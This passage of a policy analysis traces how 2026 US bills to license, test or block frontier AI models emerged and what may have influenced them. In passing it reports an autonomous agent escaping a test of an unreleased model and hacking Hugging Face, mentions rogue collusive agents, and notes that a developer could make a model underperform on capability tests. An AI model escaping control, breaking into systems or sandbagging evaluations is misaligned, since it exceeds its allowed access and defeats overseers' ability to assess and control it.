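The papers from July and August came too late to affect the June order or the June directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser's paper appeared before the administration cleared GPT-5.6 and finished its framework, but there is no evidence that it influenced either decision. All three papers could still have influenced the bills that followed. Sexton made the most direct request, for a mandatory review by CAISI or private verification organizations that would keep failing models off the market. He wanted blocks to be temporary and reversible where possible, and wanted the defenders of critical infrastructure to get access before the public. He also pointed out that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide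 before a model's launch whether to block it.

CAISI would need far more money for this. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute and the first draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill had already proposed that figure.

### Bills to require approval

Some senators were already working on a federal framework when Sexton published his memo. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

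That month Gottheimer presented the American AI Security Act. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the NSA would check whether a model could launch a cyberattack or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would take 30 days, the same as the voluntary one in Trump's order, and the NSA was one of the bodies the White House had considered in May. Gottheimer's bill therefore looks more like a compulsory version of the administration's plan than a proposal from a think tank.

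Sanders and Casar's bill went much further. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation even to develop certain advanced models, and decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work.

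Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October, would license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a system based on the supervision of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan had compared AI developers to banks in 2025, but they wanted supervision of a company's procedures. Jayapal would also put union representatives on company boards and keep AI companies out of social media.

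Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. The bill would reportedly require federal approval before release. In July, he and Republican Senator Jim Banks had sponsored a milder bill to help AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

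Schiff explained the change in a post of 13 September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He cited warnings from experts and executives, as well as developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. The day before the post, Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Schiff told a technology conference that voluntary commitments would fail because any company that slowed down for safety would fall behind its competitors.

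### Limits on the pace of development

A release licence lets the government inspect a finished model. Some researchers and legislators have become more worried about recursive self-improvement, because a company's internal models could improve very quickly without any public release for a regulator to review.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, followed, and the office of Rep. George Whitesides says it "responds directly" to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. That information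 might support a later law to slow development, but the bill's monitoring provision would not itself slow it.

The SAFE AI Act would reportedly bring licensing back by letting CAISI limit how fast models gain new capabilities. The three sponsors' announcement, published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, emphasises more familiar measures: safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, fines and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Under the bill, states could set stricter rules.

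Limiting the growth of capabilities would be hard. CAISI would need a test that measured overall ability well enough to show that a model had improved too much over the previous one. A developer could deliberately make its model do badly on the test, or improve the model in areas the test did not cover.

Governor Newsom's recommendations would instead let California cap the computing power that a company devotes to AI research done by AI, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but the cap, like other compute thresholds, would restrict companies less as algorithms improved.

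Amodei offered a third method on 30 November. Common Dreams reports that he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. If the wait applied to every new model, a company could complete at most four to six such rounds a year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thought this would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically.

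Beyer, one of the SAFE AI sponsors, cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" but named no experts. He may have meant the July statement, or the paper that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published in September. He also co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety with Whitesides, who would have known about the statement from his own bill, but sharing a caucus of more than two dozen members is not evidence of where a provision came from.

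*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to tell the government how they used AI to build new models. Less than a month later, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act included similar disclosures. Trahan had several possible sources for them, since the July statement had been public for four months by then and Anthropic's draft bill also covered automated research.

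### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's position on government approval changed more than once. When Amodei criticised a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, he asked Congress only to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 he endorsed compulsory testing modelled on drug approval, with government power to block unsafe releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that the administration used "exactly that authority" on Anthropic days later. However, Amodei had proposed a decision based on tests, and Sexton found no systematic evaluation behind the June directive.

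The draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress would have made it hard to block a model. Baker Botts explains that the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

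Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. The draft tells the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. It also sets no standards for evaluators, who would certify themselves. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself after the government had targeted it, which is a plausible motive. If such a law had been in force in June and had covered export controls, Commerce would have needed a judge's agreement before Anthropic had to withdraw Fable.

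Amodei's November proposals were much stronger. He wanted companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and independent tests that the government could use to block unsafe models. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with many of these ideas but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of them. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

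Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that if nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, an approval may only give a risky project an official stamp. This problem affects every bill to approve models one at a time. In 2024, opponents of licensing similarly warned against creating a regulator before anyone knew how to test for safety. Westover and Sheffield, however, were arguing that Amodei's plan was too weak.

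The November essay cannot have been the source of either main bill's contents. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline 11 days before the essay appeared, and Schiff introduced his bill three days after it, too soon to have written the bill in response.

### Incidents and the election

The White House began considering reviews in the spring because of Mythos. The next push came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent using its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would not have covered the breach, though the timing suggests it was a direct response. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes both incidents in structured tests and systems that a company has not offered to others, and the agent had escaped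 from a test of an unreleased model.

Lieu gave another reason for his bill. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), he said that Commerce had awkwardly resorted to an export law to keep Mythos and Fable from the public for a time. He used this episode to argue for a proper shutdown power.

The sponsors of later proposals also cited rogue agents. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts as grounds for binding standards set by the government. The letter came two days after the report that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block models, so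 it supported that demand but did not prompt it.

The incidents cannot explain all the proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed compulsory federal evaluation in 2025, and the White House had been considering reviews for more than two months when OpenAI disclosed the breach. But most of the stronger proposals, including those of Sanders, Gottheimer, Jayapal and Schiff, came afterwards. The incidents probably helped licensing proposals in a way the 2024 experiments could not, because legislators no longer had to rely on predictions about what an AI system might do.

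The bills of September and October came before the election of 3 November, so its result cannot have prompted them, though their sponsors may have had voters in mind. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Lau and colleagues cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two issues, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about their electricity bills.

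The election result matters more for which proposals survive. Schiff introduced his bill a month before the old Congress ends, which makes sense mainly as preparation for the new one. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congress also hasn't agreed on what a licensing bill should contain.

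### Grades for 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement has a documented influence on the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, whose sponsors say the bill responds to it. The sponsors have an interest in associating themselves with 1,300 AI company employees, but they were specific about what they were answering. Their explanation does not show that the signatories designed the monitoring provisions. The signatories' influence on the SAFE AI Act has not been shown, because other people were also proposing ways to slow AI development by November and that bill's sponsors credited none of them.

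Amodei probably influenced Schiff's support for monitors inside AI companies, since Schiff endorsed them the day after Amodei proposed a version of the idea. If the MONITOR Act requires such monitors, Amodei probably influenced that requirement too. This evidence does not show that he influenced Schiff's proposal to require approval before release, which several legislators had proposed earlier.

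Nobody has shown that the Institute for Law & AI influenced the June directive or that CSIS influenced the executive order. The Center for American Progress and Third Way published after the administration had acted, as did Hinton and Bengio with their paper and Americans for Responsible Innovation with its framework. Nobody has shown that any of them influenced a later bill.

The evidence is stronger for the influence of events than of reports. Several sponsors cited the rogue agents as a reason to act, and Lieu also cited the export controls on Anthropic's models. Reports may have kept the idea of licensing available after 2023, as Kingdon's theory would predict, but no sponsor of an approval bill is known to have credited a report.
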